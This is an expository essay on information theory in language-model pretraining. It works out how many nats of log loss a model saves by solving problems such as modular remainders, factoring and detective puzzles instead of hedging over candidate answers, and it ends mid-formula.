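# How much log loss a language model saves by solving a problem instead of hedging over candidate answers

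## What does log loss measure, and why ask what solving a problem is worth in it?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. During pretraining, the first long stage of training, an optimisation procedure runs the model over text that people have written and adjusts its parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. Many of those tokens are easy to guess, and many others depend on arbitrary choices by the writer. A few state the result of some thinking, and a model can predict these better by working out the result than by guessing. The resulting improvement in log loss, the measure of prediction error used in training, can largely be calculated with arithmetic.

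A book of exercises might contain the line "The remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ on division by 5 is", followed by a single digit. The digit must be 1, 2, 3 or 4, because no power of 7 is a multiple of 5. These four digits are the candidates, the answers that are still plausible given what the model has worked out so far. The model can hedge, which means spreading probability over several candidates. If it gives each digit a probability of 1/4, the hedge is even. The model can instead solve the problem. Successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and then the cycle repeats. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 1, and the model can put nearly all the probability on that digit. The printed digit is a decision token, a token that reveals which candidate is the answer.

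### Log loss and its units

The log loss at a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that hedges evenly over the four candidate answers has a log loss of −ln(1/4) = ln 4, or about 1.386. A model that solves the exercise and gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.99 has a log loss of about 0.010, and a probability of 1 would bring the loss to zero. Solving the exercise with a probability of 0.99 therefore saves about 1.376 compared with hedging.

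The unit of log loss depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives bits, and base e gives what Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, called natural units, now called nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits. An even hedge over four answers has a log loss of exactly 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to pick one thing out of four. Machine-learning work mostly uses nats.

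Log loss depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, not on how the rest is distributed. A model that gave 1/4 to the digit 1 and 3/4 to the digit 3 also has a loss of 1.386 nats when the book prints 1. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that, apart from rescaling, log loss is the only strictly proper scoring rule with this property. "Strictly proper" means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. A model that cannot narrow the answer beyond four digits therefore cannot lower its expected loss by overstating its confidence in one of them, because a confident wrong answer has a higher loss than a hedge. In exercises of this kind with randomly chosen exponents, the four remainders are equally likely, so such a model does best by giving each digit a probability of 1/4.

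The loss also depends on the text printed in the book, whether or not that text is correct. As Aboulalaâ puts it, no term in the training objective refers to the world. If a printer's error has turned the 1 into a 3, the model that did the sum correctly incurs a high loss at that token.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and forward KL divergence

A model's average loss on a given kind of token depends on two distributions. Let P be the true distribution, which is how often each token comes next in human text given everything before it, and let Q be the model's predicted distribution.

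The entropy of P is H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x), where the sum runs over the possible next tokens x. Shannon showed that it is zero only when one outcome is certain and that for n outcomes it is largest, at ln n nats, when all are equally likely. In a reliable exercise book the digit after our line is always 1, so the entropy there is zero. This is true even though the answer takes some effort to find, because P is conditional on everything already printed, including the exponent, which determines the digit. If the text is instead the record of a game in which a player throws a fair four-sided die, and the next token gives the result, nothing printed earlier determines that token and the entropy is ln 4.

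Cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), is the expected log loss of a model Q on text drawn from the true distribution P. A model that hedges evenly over four outcomes has a cross-entropy of ln 4 on both the exercise and the die, so we can't tell the two texts apart from the loss alone.

Forward KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) does separate them. Its formula is Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), and since the logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, it equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy. Put the other way round:

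cross-entropy = entropy + forward KL divergence

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this identity for language models as a formal proposition, with the corollary that exactly the same parameters minimise the loss and the divergence. The entropy is a property of the text, and no predictor can achieve a lower average loss. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to models of particle-physics data, calls the entropy the "irreducible loss". The divergence is the rest of the expected loss, which a better model could remove. For the even hedge over four digits, the two parts are as follows, in nats.

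| What the digit reports | Entropy | Forward KL | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise, in a book that is always right | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| The exercise, in a book that misprints one answer in ten | 0.435 | 0.951 | 1.386 |
| The throw of a fair four-sided die | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

The middle row assumes that a misprint is equally likely to be any of the three wrong digits. A model that solves the exercise and correctly estimates the misprint rate would give 0.9 to the right digit and 1/30 to each of the others. Its expected loss would be 0.435 nats, the lowest any model could achieve under this assumption.

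"Forward" specifies the direction of the KL divergence, which matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Aboulalaâ complains that many accounts of training describe minimising a "distance" without giving its direction. The forward version averages over what people wrote, while the reverse version averages over what the model would write. The reverse version is infinite for the even hedge in the reliable book, because the hedge puts weight on digits that the book never prints. Pretraining uses the forward version, with a large sample of human text in place of P.

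For real text nobody knows P, so the split between the two parts is an estimate. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest average loss among a collection of models as a stand-in for the entropy of the text, and gets about 0.71 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter of English). This figure is strictly an upper bound on the entropy, because it also includes the loss from anything that none of the models worked out. If every model in the collection hedged on the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰, their 2 bits would be counted as irreducible.

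### From one token to a whole text

A text is a sequence of tokens, and a model assigns a probability to the whole of it by the chain rule of probability. The probability of the sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

Q(w₁, …, w_T) = Q(w₁) × Q(w₂ | w₁) × … × Q(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

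The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log loss of a text is the sum of the log losses of its tokens. Aboulalaâ derives forward KL divergence as a similar sum over positions, weighting each context by how often it occurs. We can therefore measure how much of the text's removable loss comes from the decision token of an exercise.

Because of this additivity, the total loss does not depend on how a writer splits up an answer. Suppose the book prints "is odd, namely 1". Leaving aside the choice of wording, a hedging model gives "odd" a probability of 1/2, since two of the four candidates are odd, and then gives the digit 1 a probability of 1/2, since 1 and 3 remain. Each of these two tokens adds 0.693 nats, so the total is 1.386 as before. Shannon required that any measure of uncertainty give the same total when a choice is broken into successive choices, with each later choice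 weighted by how often it arises.

Each token's probability in the sum is conditional on the tokens that actually preceded it. Training a model this way is called teacher forcing, which *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. If the model puts most of its probability on 3 when the next token in the book is 1, training records the loss at that position, then supplies the 1 and moves on, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. When generating text, the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, a generated text of 200 tokens has a more than 86 per cent chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing the two processes, and every loss calculated from here on is for teacher forcing.

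Teacher forcing also means that failing to solve a problem raises the loss only where the answer first appears. If the next sentence of the book is "Hence 7¹⁰⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 5", the 1 after the minus sign adds almost no loss, because the model has already seen the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle with the same structure. The prompt lists the edges of a graph in which several arms run out from a central node, and names the node at the end of one arm as the goal. The model has to predict the path from the centre to the goal. The first step is hard because it requires finding out which arm leads to the goal. With four arms, spreading probability evenly over the possible first steps again gives a loss of 1.386 nats. Once the first step is in the text, the model can predict most of the remaining nodes with almost no loss by looking up one edge at a time.

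The computation that lowers the loss at the decision token can start at earlier tokens. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the computation at each position can use results from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that the training signal flows back along the same connections. A loss at the digit can therefore adjust what the model computes while it is reading the exponent.

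### Why the amount matters

Pretraining shapes a model only through this sum of log losses, so solving a problem matters in pretraining only to the extent that it lowers the sum.

Human writing often omits the thinking behind it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a physics student interviewing a professor. The professor thinks in silence before answering, but the transcript goes straight from the question to the answer. To predict that answer well, a model has to work out what the professor worked out during the pause. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, adds that people write much of their text over hours or days, while a model must predict each token of it within a fixed number of serial steps, which he puts at roughly 200 for GPT-4. He concludes that predicting text can take more ability than its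 writers had, though others dispute this at least in part.

The log loss a model saves by solving a problem depends on how much probability it gave the right answer before and after solving it, not on how hard the problem was. If a mathematician spends ten years finding out which of four values a constant takes, and a model finds the four equally plausible, solving the problem would save the model at most 1.386 nats on the digit that reports the result. It would save the same amount on the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ if four remainders seemed equally plausible. Solving an easy question with fifty equally plausible answers can save more than solving a deep one with two.

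This reasoning covers pretraining, but current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the updates depend on how well the model does at a task, as *If Anyone Builds It* explains. Also, the saving is a difference in loss, and we can't infer from it alone how strongly training pushes a model towards the computation that would produce it.

*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) measures a quantity of this kind on real writing. One model writes a forecast of a hidden passage in a technical paper, and Ranard measures how much the forecast raises the probability that a second model gives to the passage.

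The value of solving a problem has two parts. One is the saving at the decision token, which is the log loss of the hedge minus the log loss of the prediction made after solving. In the exercise, solving saved 1.376 of the hedge's 1.386 nats. The other is how large that saving is relative to the loss of the whole text. Developers usually report loss as an average, in nats per token, so if the exercise sits in a chapter of 1,000 tokens, saving 1.376 nats lowers the chapter's average by about 0.0014.

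## How many nats does settling on the right candidate save?

The exercise on the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ had four candidates, but the same calculation works for any number of them. A model that splits its probability evenly among k candidates has a log loss of −ln(1/k) = ln k, whichever of them the text prints. If a model has solved the problem correctly and is certain of the answer, its log loss is 0 when the text prints the right answer, so solving the problem saves ln k nats.

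| Equally plausible candidates | Saving in nats | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 6.64 |

The saving grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each doubling adds 0.69 nats, whether from 2 to 4 or from 500 to 1,000. Settling on one of a hundred candidates saves less than seven times as much as settling on one of two, although there are fifty times as many candidates. To save 10 nats on a single answer, a model would have to start from about 22,000 equally plausible candidates. Jost describes the same property of the logarithm for ecologists in *Entropy and diversity*. A community of eight equally common species has an entropy of 3 bits and a community of sixteen has 4 bits, although most biologists would call the second twice as diverse.

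The saving grows slowly with the number of candidates because it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If solving raises the probability of the right answer from p to q, the saving is ln(q/p) nats. The ratio q/p can be at most 2 with two candidates and at most 100 with a hundred.

### Uneven hedges

A model usually finds some candidates more plausible than others. Solving the problem saves −ln p nats, where p is the probability that the hedge put on the right answer, so it saves most when the model thought the right answer was unlikely. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to one candidate and 0.1 to each of three others. If the first candidate is right, the saving is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. If one of the other three is right, the saving is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, the same as for an even hedge over ten candidates.

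Before the answer appears, we can calculate only an expected saving. Suppose that over many problems of this kind the favourite is right 70 per cent of the time and each outsider 10 per cent. The expected saving is

0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94 nats

This is also the entropy of the hedge, since the two formulas are the same sum. The exponential of 0.94 is about 2.6, so settling on the right candidate saves as much, on average, as it would if the model hedged evenly over 2.6 candidates. Jost recommends this conversion for species, and ecologists call the result the effective number. The four candidates here have an effective number of only 2.6 because the model already leans towards one of them.

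The expected saving equals the entropy of the hedge when the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives probability p are right a fraction p of the time. If the favourite were right only 40 per cent of the time, and each outsider 20 per cent, the expected saving would rise to 1.52 nats, because the saving is larger when an outsider is right and that would happen more often. If the favourite were right 90 per cent of the time, the expected saving would fall to 0.55 nats. The entropy is 0.94 nats in all of these cases, since it depends only on the model's probabilities.

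In general, the expected saving is the cross-entropy of the hedge, which is the entropy of the true frequencies plus a forward KL divergence. For the favourite that wins 40 per cent of the time, the entropy is 1.33 nats and the divergence is 0.19 nats. The model could save the 0.19 nats without solving anything, by lowering its confidence in the favourite. Unless the hedge was calibrated to begin with, part of a measured fall in loss on problems like these may therefore come from better calibration rather than solving.

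### Ruling out some of the candidates

A model that partly solves a problem by correctly narrowing k equally plausible candidates to m lowers its log loss from ln k to ln m, which saves ln(k/m) nats. In the exercise, the model might notice only that the exponent is even. Even powers of 7 leave a remainder of 4 or 1 when divided by 5, so this rules out two of the four digits and saves ln(4/2), or 0.69 nats. If the model then notices that 100 is a multiple of 4, only the digit 1 remains, and it saves another 0.69 nats.

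The two savings add up to ln 4. In general, narrowing k candidates to m and then to one saves ln(k/m) + ln(m/1) = ln k, whatever m is. Intermediate numbers also cancel when there are more stages, so the total depends only on how many candidates the model starts and ends with.

Some stages can save much more than others. The lecture slides *ORIE 4742* contain a game in which one player hides a submarine in one of 64 squares and the other shoots at one square per round. The first miss yields only 0.023 bits of information. After 32 misses the total is 1 bit, and after 48 it is 2 bits. If the 49th shot hits, it yields 4 bits, because 16 squares were still possible, and the total reaches 6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 64. By the same arithmetic, a language model that rules out candidates one at a time saves very little until few are left.

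The fraction of the loss removed is a poor guide to the fraction of candidates removed. Cutting 100 candidates to 50 leaves 85 per cent of the log loss. Jost gets the same 85 per cent when he compares 50 bird species in Costa Rica with a pool that adds 50 different species from Indonesia, and he warns that the ratio makes two completely distinct communities look similar.

When the hedge is uneven and the model rules out some candidates, scaling up the rest in proportion, it saves minus the logarithm of the total probability that the remaining candidates held before the scaling. In the earlier example, ruling out one outsider saves −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. Ruling out the favourite saves −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, provided that the favourite was wrong.

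### Answers of several tokens

Most answers take more than one token. By the chain rule, the loss of ln k nats from hedging evenly over k candidates is the sum of the losses on the answer's tokens. How it is divided among them depends on where the candidates diverge.

Suppose a puzzle has three equally plausible answers, San Diego, San Francisco and Fresno, and each word is one token. Two answers begin with "San", so a hedging model gives "San" a probability of 2/3 and "Fresno" 1/3. If the first token is "San", the model then gives "Diego" and "Francisco" 1/2 each. The losses in nats are as follows.

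| Answer in the text | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| San Francisco | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Fresno | 1.10 | none | 1.10 |

The total loss from hedging is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, whichever city is right. A model that has solved the puzzle has zero loss at these tokens, so it saves the full 1.10 nats. That saving is split across two decision tokens for San Diego and falls on one for Fresno.

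The saving here is in the answer's total log loss, not its average per token. Researchers often compare multiple-choice answers by dividing each answer's log probability by its length, which *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes as standard. That would give San Diego a loss of 0.55 per token and Fresno 1.10, although the model assigns them equal probability. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that dividing by length has worked well in practice but has little theoretical justification so far.

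A long answer does not by itself bring a large saving. If a model knows two proverbs by heart and can't tell which one a character is about to quote, solving saves at most ln 2 nats, however long the proverbs are, because the rest follows from the first word that differs. The saving grows slowly with the number of candidates, but that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In a long number, for example, each digit can multiply the candidates by ten. The product of 3,847 and 6,219 is 23,924,493. A model that hedged evenly over ten digits at each of the eight positions would lose 8 × 2.30, or 18.4 nats. A rough estimate gives the first digit, and 7 × 9 = 63 gives the last. A model that worked out only those two digits and hedged evenly over the other six would still lose 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million.

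### One answer in several wordings

So far, each candidate answer has had only one wording. In ordinary prose, a writer can state the same answer in many ways, so a model that has solved the problem still has to predict the wording. Suppose a text reads "The remainder is" and, whatever the remainder, the model assigns probability 0.6 to a bare figure coming next, 0.3 to a bare word, and 0.1 to "equal to" followed by a figure. With an even hedge over four remainders, the losses in nats are:

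| Wording in the text | Loss when hedging | Loss after solving | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 1.90 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| "one" | 2.59 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| "equal to 1" | 3.69 | 2.30 | 1.39 |

The probability of each phrase is the probability of the answer times the probability of the wording given that answer. Solving the problem raises the first factor from 1/4 to 1 and doesn't change the second, so it saves ln 4 nats for every phrase. The remaining loss comes from uncertainty about how the writer will word the answer.

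In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, most of the uncertainty is about wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats. Combining the two strings that mean Paris gives an entropy over meanings of 0.33 nats. If the model is calibrated, finding out which city is the capital would save it 0.33 nats on average, and the other 0.62 (figures are rounded) would remain as uncertainty about phrasing. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) makes the general point that a model can be certain of a fact and still look very uncertain if judged by its token probabilities.

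Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition. Different strings for the same concept share a limited amount of probability, so a correct but unusual phrase can score below a wrong but common one. When asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", leaving little for "whirlpool bath", the only sensible option among the answer choices.

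In another example from Holtzman and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 has to explain why a bar closed. The log probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16, and the log probability of "it was 3:30AM" was about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the small change in wording added about 4 nats of loss, as much as hedging evenly over 55 candidates. They then put the explanation first and measured the log probability of the words about the bar closing, which was about −12 with either explanation. An unusual wording adds loss when the model has to predict it, but much less, if any, when the model only has to read it.

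Context can remove much of this loss. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, argue that a question directs a model towards the right concept but doesn't indicate which synonym to use, while a list of the permitted answers does. They couldn't directly measure how much probability synonyms take, since nobody has a full list of them, but it can't exceed the probability that falls outside the listed answers. When the prompt listed the answers and included two worked examples, they found that competition from synonyms could have changed the choice of models trained to follow instructions in at most 5 per cent of cases.

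But accuracy did not always improve when models put more probability on the listed answers, and for some models, including OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3, it dropped substantially. A model can therefore lower its loss on answers by learning how a particular book phrases them, without getting better at finding them. To measure how much loss solving saves, we have to compare predictions made with the same knowledge of the wording.

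Separating uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its wording in free text also requires judging which strings state the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues used a second model to test whether each of two answers implied the other. When they checked 300 of its judgements by hand, it was right 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. Hoche and colleagues found that such models gave an average similarity score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence with the same meaning. They chose those pairs to expose a weakness, so the result doesn't contradict the hand check, but it suggests that the split between answer and wording will be rough where writers vary a lot in how much they say.

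### The saving as a gambler's profit

The saving can also be interpreted in terms of money, an idea that goes back to Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Suppose four evenly matched horses race, and a bookmaker pays back four dollars for every dollar bet on the winner. A gambler who spreads his capital evenly over the horses ends with what he started with. A gambler who knows the winner bets everything on it and ends with four times as much. The logarithm of his wealth grows by ln 4, the same as the saving in nats from settling on the right one of four equally likely candidates.

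Suppose the gambler hedges unevenly and puts a fraction p of his capital on the horse that wins. If he had known the winner, he would have bet everything on it and ended with 1/p times as much money. His log wealth would have been higher by −ln p whatever odds the bookmaker offered, because the odds are the same in both cases. Kelly also showed that a partly informative tip raises the best growth rate over many bets by the entropy of the result minus the entropy that remains after the tip, so long as the bookmaker takes no cut. A tip that narrows four equally likely horses to two therefore raises the growth rate by ln 2 per bet, which is also how much log loss a model saves by narrowing four equally likely candidates to two.

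Kelly used the logarithm because his gambler reinvests his winnings, so his gains multiply from one bet to the next and their logarithms add. He contrasted this gambler with one whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That man should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected payoff every time instead of hedging. A language model in pretraining is like the gambler who reinvests, because the probability it gives to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens.

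## Which doubts can thinking remove?

A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers loses 1.386 nats on both the remainder exercise and the four-sided die. Thinking can eliminate the loss on the exercise because the doubt is computational, meaning that the context determines the answer and the model only has to work it out. It can't reduce the loss on the die, where the doubt is informational, meaning that the context doesn't determine the answer.

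Many hedges mix doubt that thinking can remove with doubt that it can't. Suppose a detective story has four suspects who all look equally plausible to a casual reader. A careful reader could use the clues to rule out two of them, but the clues don't favor either of the other two. When the story names the culprit, the casual reader's log loss is ln 4 nats. Careful reading would save ln 2 of that, and the other ln 2 comes from a choice that only the author knows.

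Informational doubt is common because writers know things they don't put on the page. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) lists facts, events, intentions, goals, beliefs and social context among the things that shape what people write next. If a letter says "I'll meet you at", the hour that follows may depend on a phone call the letter never mentions. A transcript of the call would help a model predict the hour, but thinking longer about the letter would not.

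Even when the entropy is close to zero, thinking may not remove a model's doubt. People nearly always continue "The capital of Burkina Faso is" with "Ouagadougou", but a model that never learned this can't deduce it from the sentence. It needs more training or a reference book. Thinking removes a doubt only if the answer follows from the context and what the model has learned.

### Factors and hashes

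In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes, such as "2021, 43, 47". Given that both primes have two digits and the smaller comes first, the size of the product leaves six candidates for the smaller one: 23, 29, 31, 37, 41 and 43. A model that spreads its probability evenly over these has a log loss of ln 6, or 1.79 nats. Dividing 2021 by each candidate shows that only 43 works, so a model that does the division can put all its probability on 43 and save the full 1.79 nats.

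If the primes have 300 digits each, the product still determines them, but nobody knows how to find them in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers. There are about 1.3 × 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length. A model that assigns them all equal probability loses about 684 nats on the first factor, or 2.28 nats per digit, which is almost the ln 10 (2.30 nats) it would lose by guessing each digit uniformly. The true conditional entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and it reaches that only if the list gives the two primes in random order. Once the first factor is in the text, a single division gives the second.

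Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext, the text that was hashed. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, and is designed to be easy to compute and very hard to reverse. How much of the doubt about the plaintext is computational depends on how many texts could have produced the hash.

Suppose the plaintext is a password, with 2⁴⁰ passwords equally likely. A model that can't use the hash loses 40 bits, or 27.7 nats. If the hash is 256 bits long, almost certainly no two of these passwords share a hash, so the true entropy given the hash is practically zero and the whole loss is computational. If the hash is only 32 bits long, about 256 passwords share each hash. A predictor with unlimited time could hash every password and keep those that match, but it would still have to hedge over the matches. It would save 22.2 nats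 and lose the remaining 5.5.

The order in which a text gives its facts affects how much of a model's doubt more computation could remove. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that two primes followed by their product are much easier to model than the product followed by the primes. With the primes first, a model has to hedge over them, but it can then get the product by multiplying. By the chain rule, a predictor with unlimited computing time has the same total expected loss in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that this equality fails for predictors with limited time if one-way permutations exist. These are one-to-one scramblings that are easy to compute but infeasible to undo, and most cryptographers assume they exist.

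The effect also appears in experiments with rule 30, a simple rule that updates a row of black and white cells, setting each cell according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe that the rule is hard to run backwards. When a transformer saw the starting row and predicted the row eight steps later, its loss fell to the true entropy. When transformers predicted the starting row from the later one, their loss stayed above the true entropy.

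### Does predicting a text take more than writing it?

Someone can write the list of products by choosing primes and multiplying them, but a model has to factor the products to predict the list with the lowest possible loss. Yudkowsky uses lists like this in arguing that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same point to rebut the idea that a language model can't get smarter than the smartest human writers.

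Detective stories are a more ordinary example, which Finzi and colleagues take from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the culprit's name from the evidence, a model has to work out who did it. The story's author may have picked the culprit first and then invented the evidence, without making that inference.

In a small version of this situation, Finzi and colleagues applied four steps of rule 30 to 32 random bits and trained a language model to predict the result from the original bits with h of them hidden. The model's loss converged to h bits, which corresponds to the 2ʰ equally likely ways of filling in the hidden bits. That much of the doubt was informational, and the model learned to remove the rest. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, even though the program that generated the data only had to apply the rule and delete h bits. This is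 consistent with the model running every possible filling through the rule and discarding those that disagree with the output so far, but the loss curves alone can't establish that it works this way.

In a second experiment, the text was a sequence of 512 symbols, each drawn at random with probabilities that depended on the previous symbol. The model's input included some of these probabilities but not others. The model learned to use the given probabilities and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, and it reached the loss expected of a predictor that does both, even though the program that generated the sequence did no estimation.

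These experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that prediction can require computation that the writer never performed. He also wrote that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that this comparison was something like a type error. He argued that human brains also work partly by predicting their sensory input, and that predicting it perfectly would take unlimited ability too. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise describes the brain's learning as a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. Kulveit considered comparing fixed levels of performance instead, but this gives no ranking, because people would fail to match GPT-4's loss on internet text and GPT-4 would fail at much of what people do.

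Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that a perfect loss is far harder to reach than human ability, but he doubted that a task's difficulty means much when a model is nowhere near perfect. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before playing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but random play wins a third of the time. Similarly, predicting the move with zero log loss may be infeasible, but anyone can achieve a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, by giving each move equal probability. The difficulty of a prediction task therefore depends on the target loss.

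In his main comment, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person will write, or by predicting the reasoning a person would write down. The loss function doesn't settle this. He compared asking a model for the outcome of a news story with asking it to predict someone reasoning step by step about that outcome. If the second gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people write down. He expected each approach to be better in some respects.

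Yudkowsky told Kulveit he had meant only that human ability isn't enough to solve the whole prediction task. He was rebutting the argument that a model trained on human text has no reason to learn abilities that people lack. Kulveit accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion and objected only to his reasoning. Both therefore accept that log loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the writer's level wherever computational doubt remains. For example, factoring a 600-digit product would save 684 nats, whether or not any model can do it.

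But however large that reward is, a given model may not learn to solve the problem. Kulveit gave the example of lottery numbers, which some people try hard to predict without success. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that current designs, with a realistic size and amount of training text, could become nearly perfect predictors, and gave factoring as a case where they would fail. Someone replied that a model could become dangerous without being able to reverse hashes, and that it was unknown whether current methods could produce such a model. Whether a model learns to solve a problem depends on which computations it can carry out and which of them training finds, and neither can be determined from the loss function or the entropy of the text.

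### Entropy for predictors with limits

Shannon's entropy treats the factors of a 600-digit number as known once the number is known. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with an entropy that depends on who is predicting. They start from a set V of permitted predictors, which might be all models of a certain size. The V-entropy of an answer Y given a context X is the lowest expected log loss that the predictors in V can achieve:

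H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the answer after seeing the context, and "inf" means the greatest lower bound. If V contains every possible predictor, V-entropy equals Shannon's entropy. Adding predictors to V can lower V-entropy but never raise it.

The V-entropy therefore splits a hedge into two parts:

H_V(Y | X) = H(Y | X) + gap

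The entropy H(Y | X) is the informational part. The gap is the smallest average forward KL divergence that predictors in V can achieve, and it covers calculations they can't do and facts they lack. In the remainder exercise, the entropy is 0. If V contains only predictors that ignore the exponent, the gap is ln 4. Adding a predictor that applies the cycle of remainders reduces the gap to 0.

Xu and colleagues define the V-information from X to Y as the V-entropy of Y without X minus its V-entropy with X. In the exercise, the exponent carries ln 4 nats of Shannon information about the digit but no V-information for predictors that can't use it. Xu and colleagues stress that computation can create V-information but never Shannon information. Their example is decrypting a message, which adds no Shannon information because the encrypted text already determines the message, but makes the content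 usable for a reader who can't break the code. Similarly, the words "100 is a multiple of 4" add no Shannon information to the exercise, but they may help a weak predictor find the digit.

The split between removable and irreducible loss is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody knows the text's true entropy. If a stronger model has a lower expected loss on some kind of answer, at least the difference was removable from the weaker model's loss. If it doesn't, the doubt may still come from too little computation. For example, when Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the result of 48 steps of rule 30 on a row of 64 cells, the loss didn't fall during training, even though the starting row completely determines the result.

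Models can learn to predict other deterministic sequences that look random at first. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), transformers trained on permuted congruential generators, short programs that produce random-looking numbers, learned to predict sequences from generators with parameters they had never seen. To exceed 90 per cent accuracy, they needed a number of earlier outputs that grew as the square root of the generator's modulus, which sets how many internal states it can have. Training in stages of increasing difficulty was also essential, and without it a model might have hedged on the same sequences indefinitely.

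V-entropy has a limitation here, according to Finzi and colleagues. It can limit how long a predictor takes to run, but it doesn't count the cost of finding the predictor. The best member of V may therefore be one that no realistic training would produce. Their own measure starts with the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among programs that run within a time limit T. Here X is the whole dataset, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is its expected log loss in bits. They call that loss the time-bounded entropy and the length of the program the epiplexity. A longer program is worthwhile only if it saves more bits of loss than it adds in length. For example, if a routine for finding remainders adds 1,000 bits to the program and saves 2 bits per exercise, the best program includes it only when the dataset contains more than 500 such exercises.

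Data can have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The true entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, but a predictor with feasible computing time would have a log loss of close to a million bits, and the best such predictor would be hardly longer than a program that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Nearly all the doubt is computational, but the model has almost nothing to learn. Both quantities are also hard to estimate. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the two existing methods for estimating epiplexity naturally gives a signal that takes little enough compute to guide training batch by batch.

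### When the writer slips

Writers' own mistakes limit the saving in the same way as misprints in the exercise book. Suppose that people who write out the remainder exercise give a wrong digit 5 per cent of the time, and that each of the three wrong digits is equally likely. The expected loss of a perfect solver that knows this error rate is

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln(0.05/3) = 0.253 nats

Solving therefore saves 1.133 nats on average, instead of 1.386. It saves 1.335 nats when the writer is right, but when the writer slips, the solver does 2.71 nats worse than the even hedge. The average saving here is the V-information that the exponent carries for such a solver. The saving on a single exercise, which can be negative, is what *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls pointwise V-information.

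With k candidates and an error rate e spread evenly over the wrong ones, the expected saving is

ln k + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e ln(e/(k − 1))

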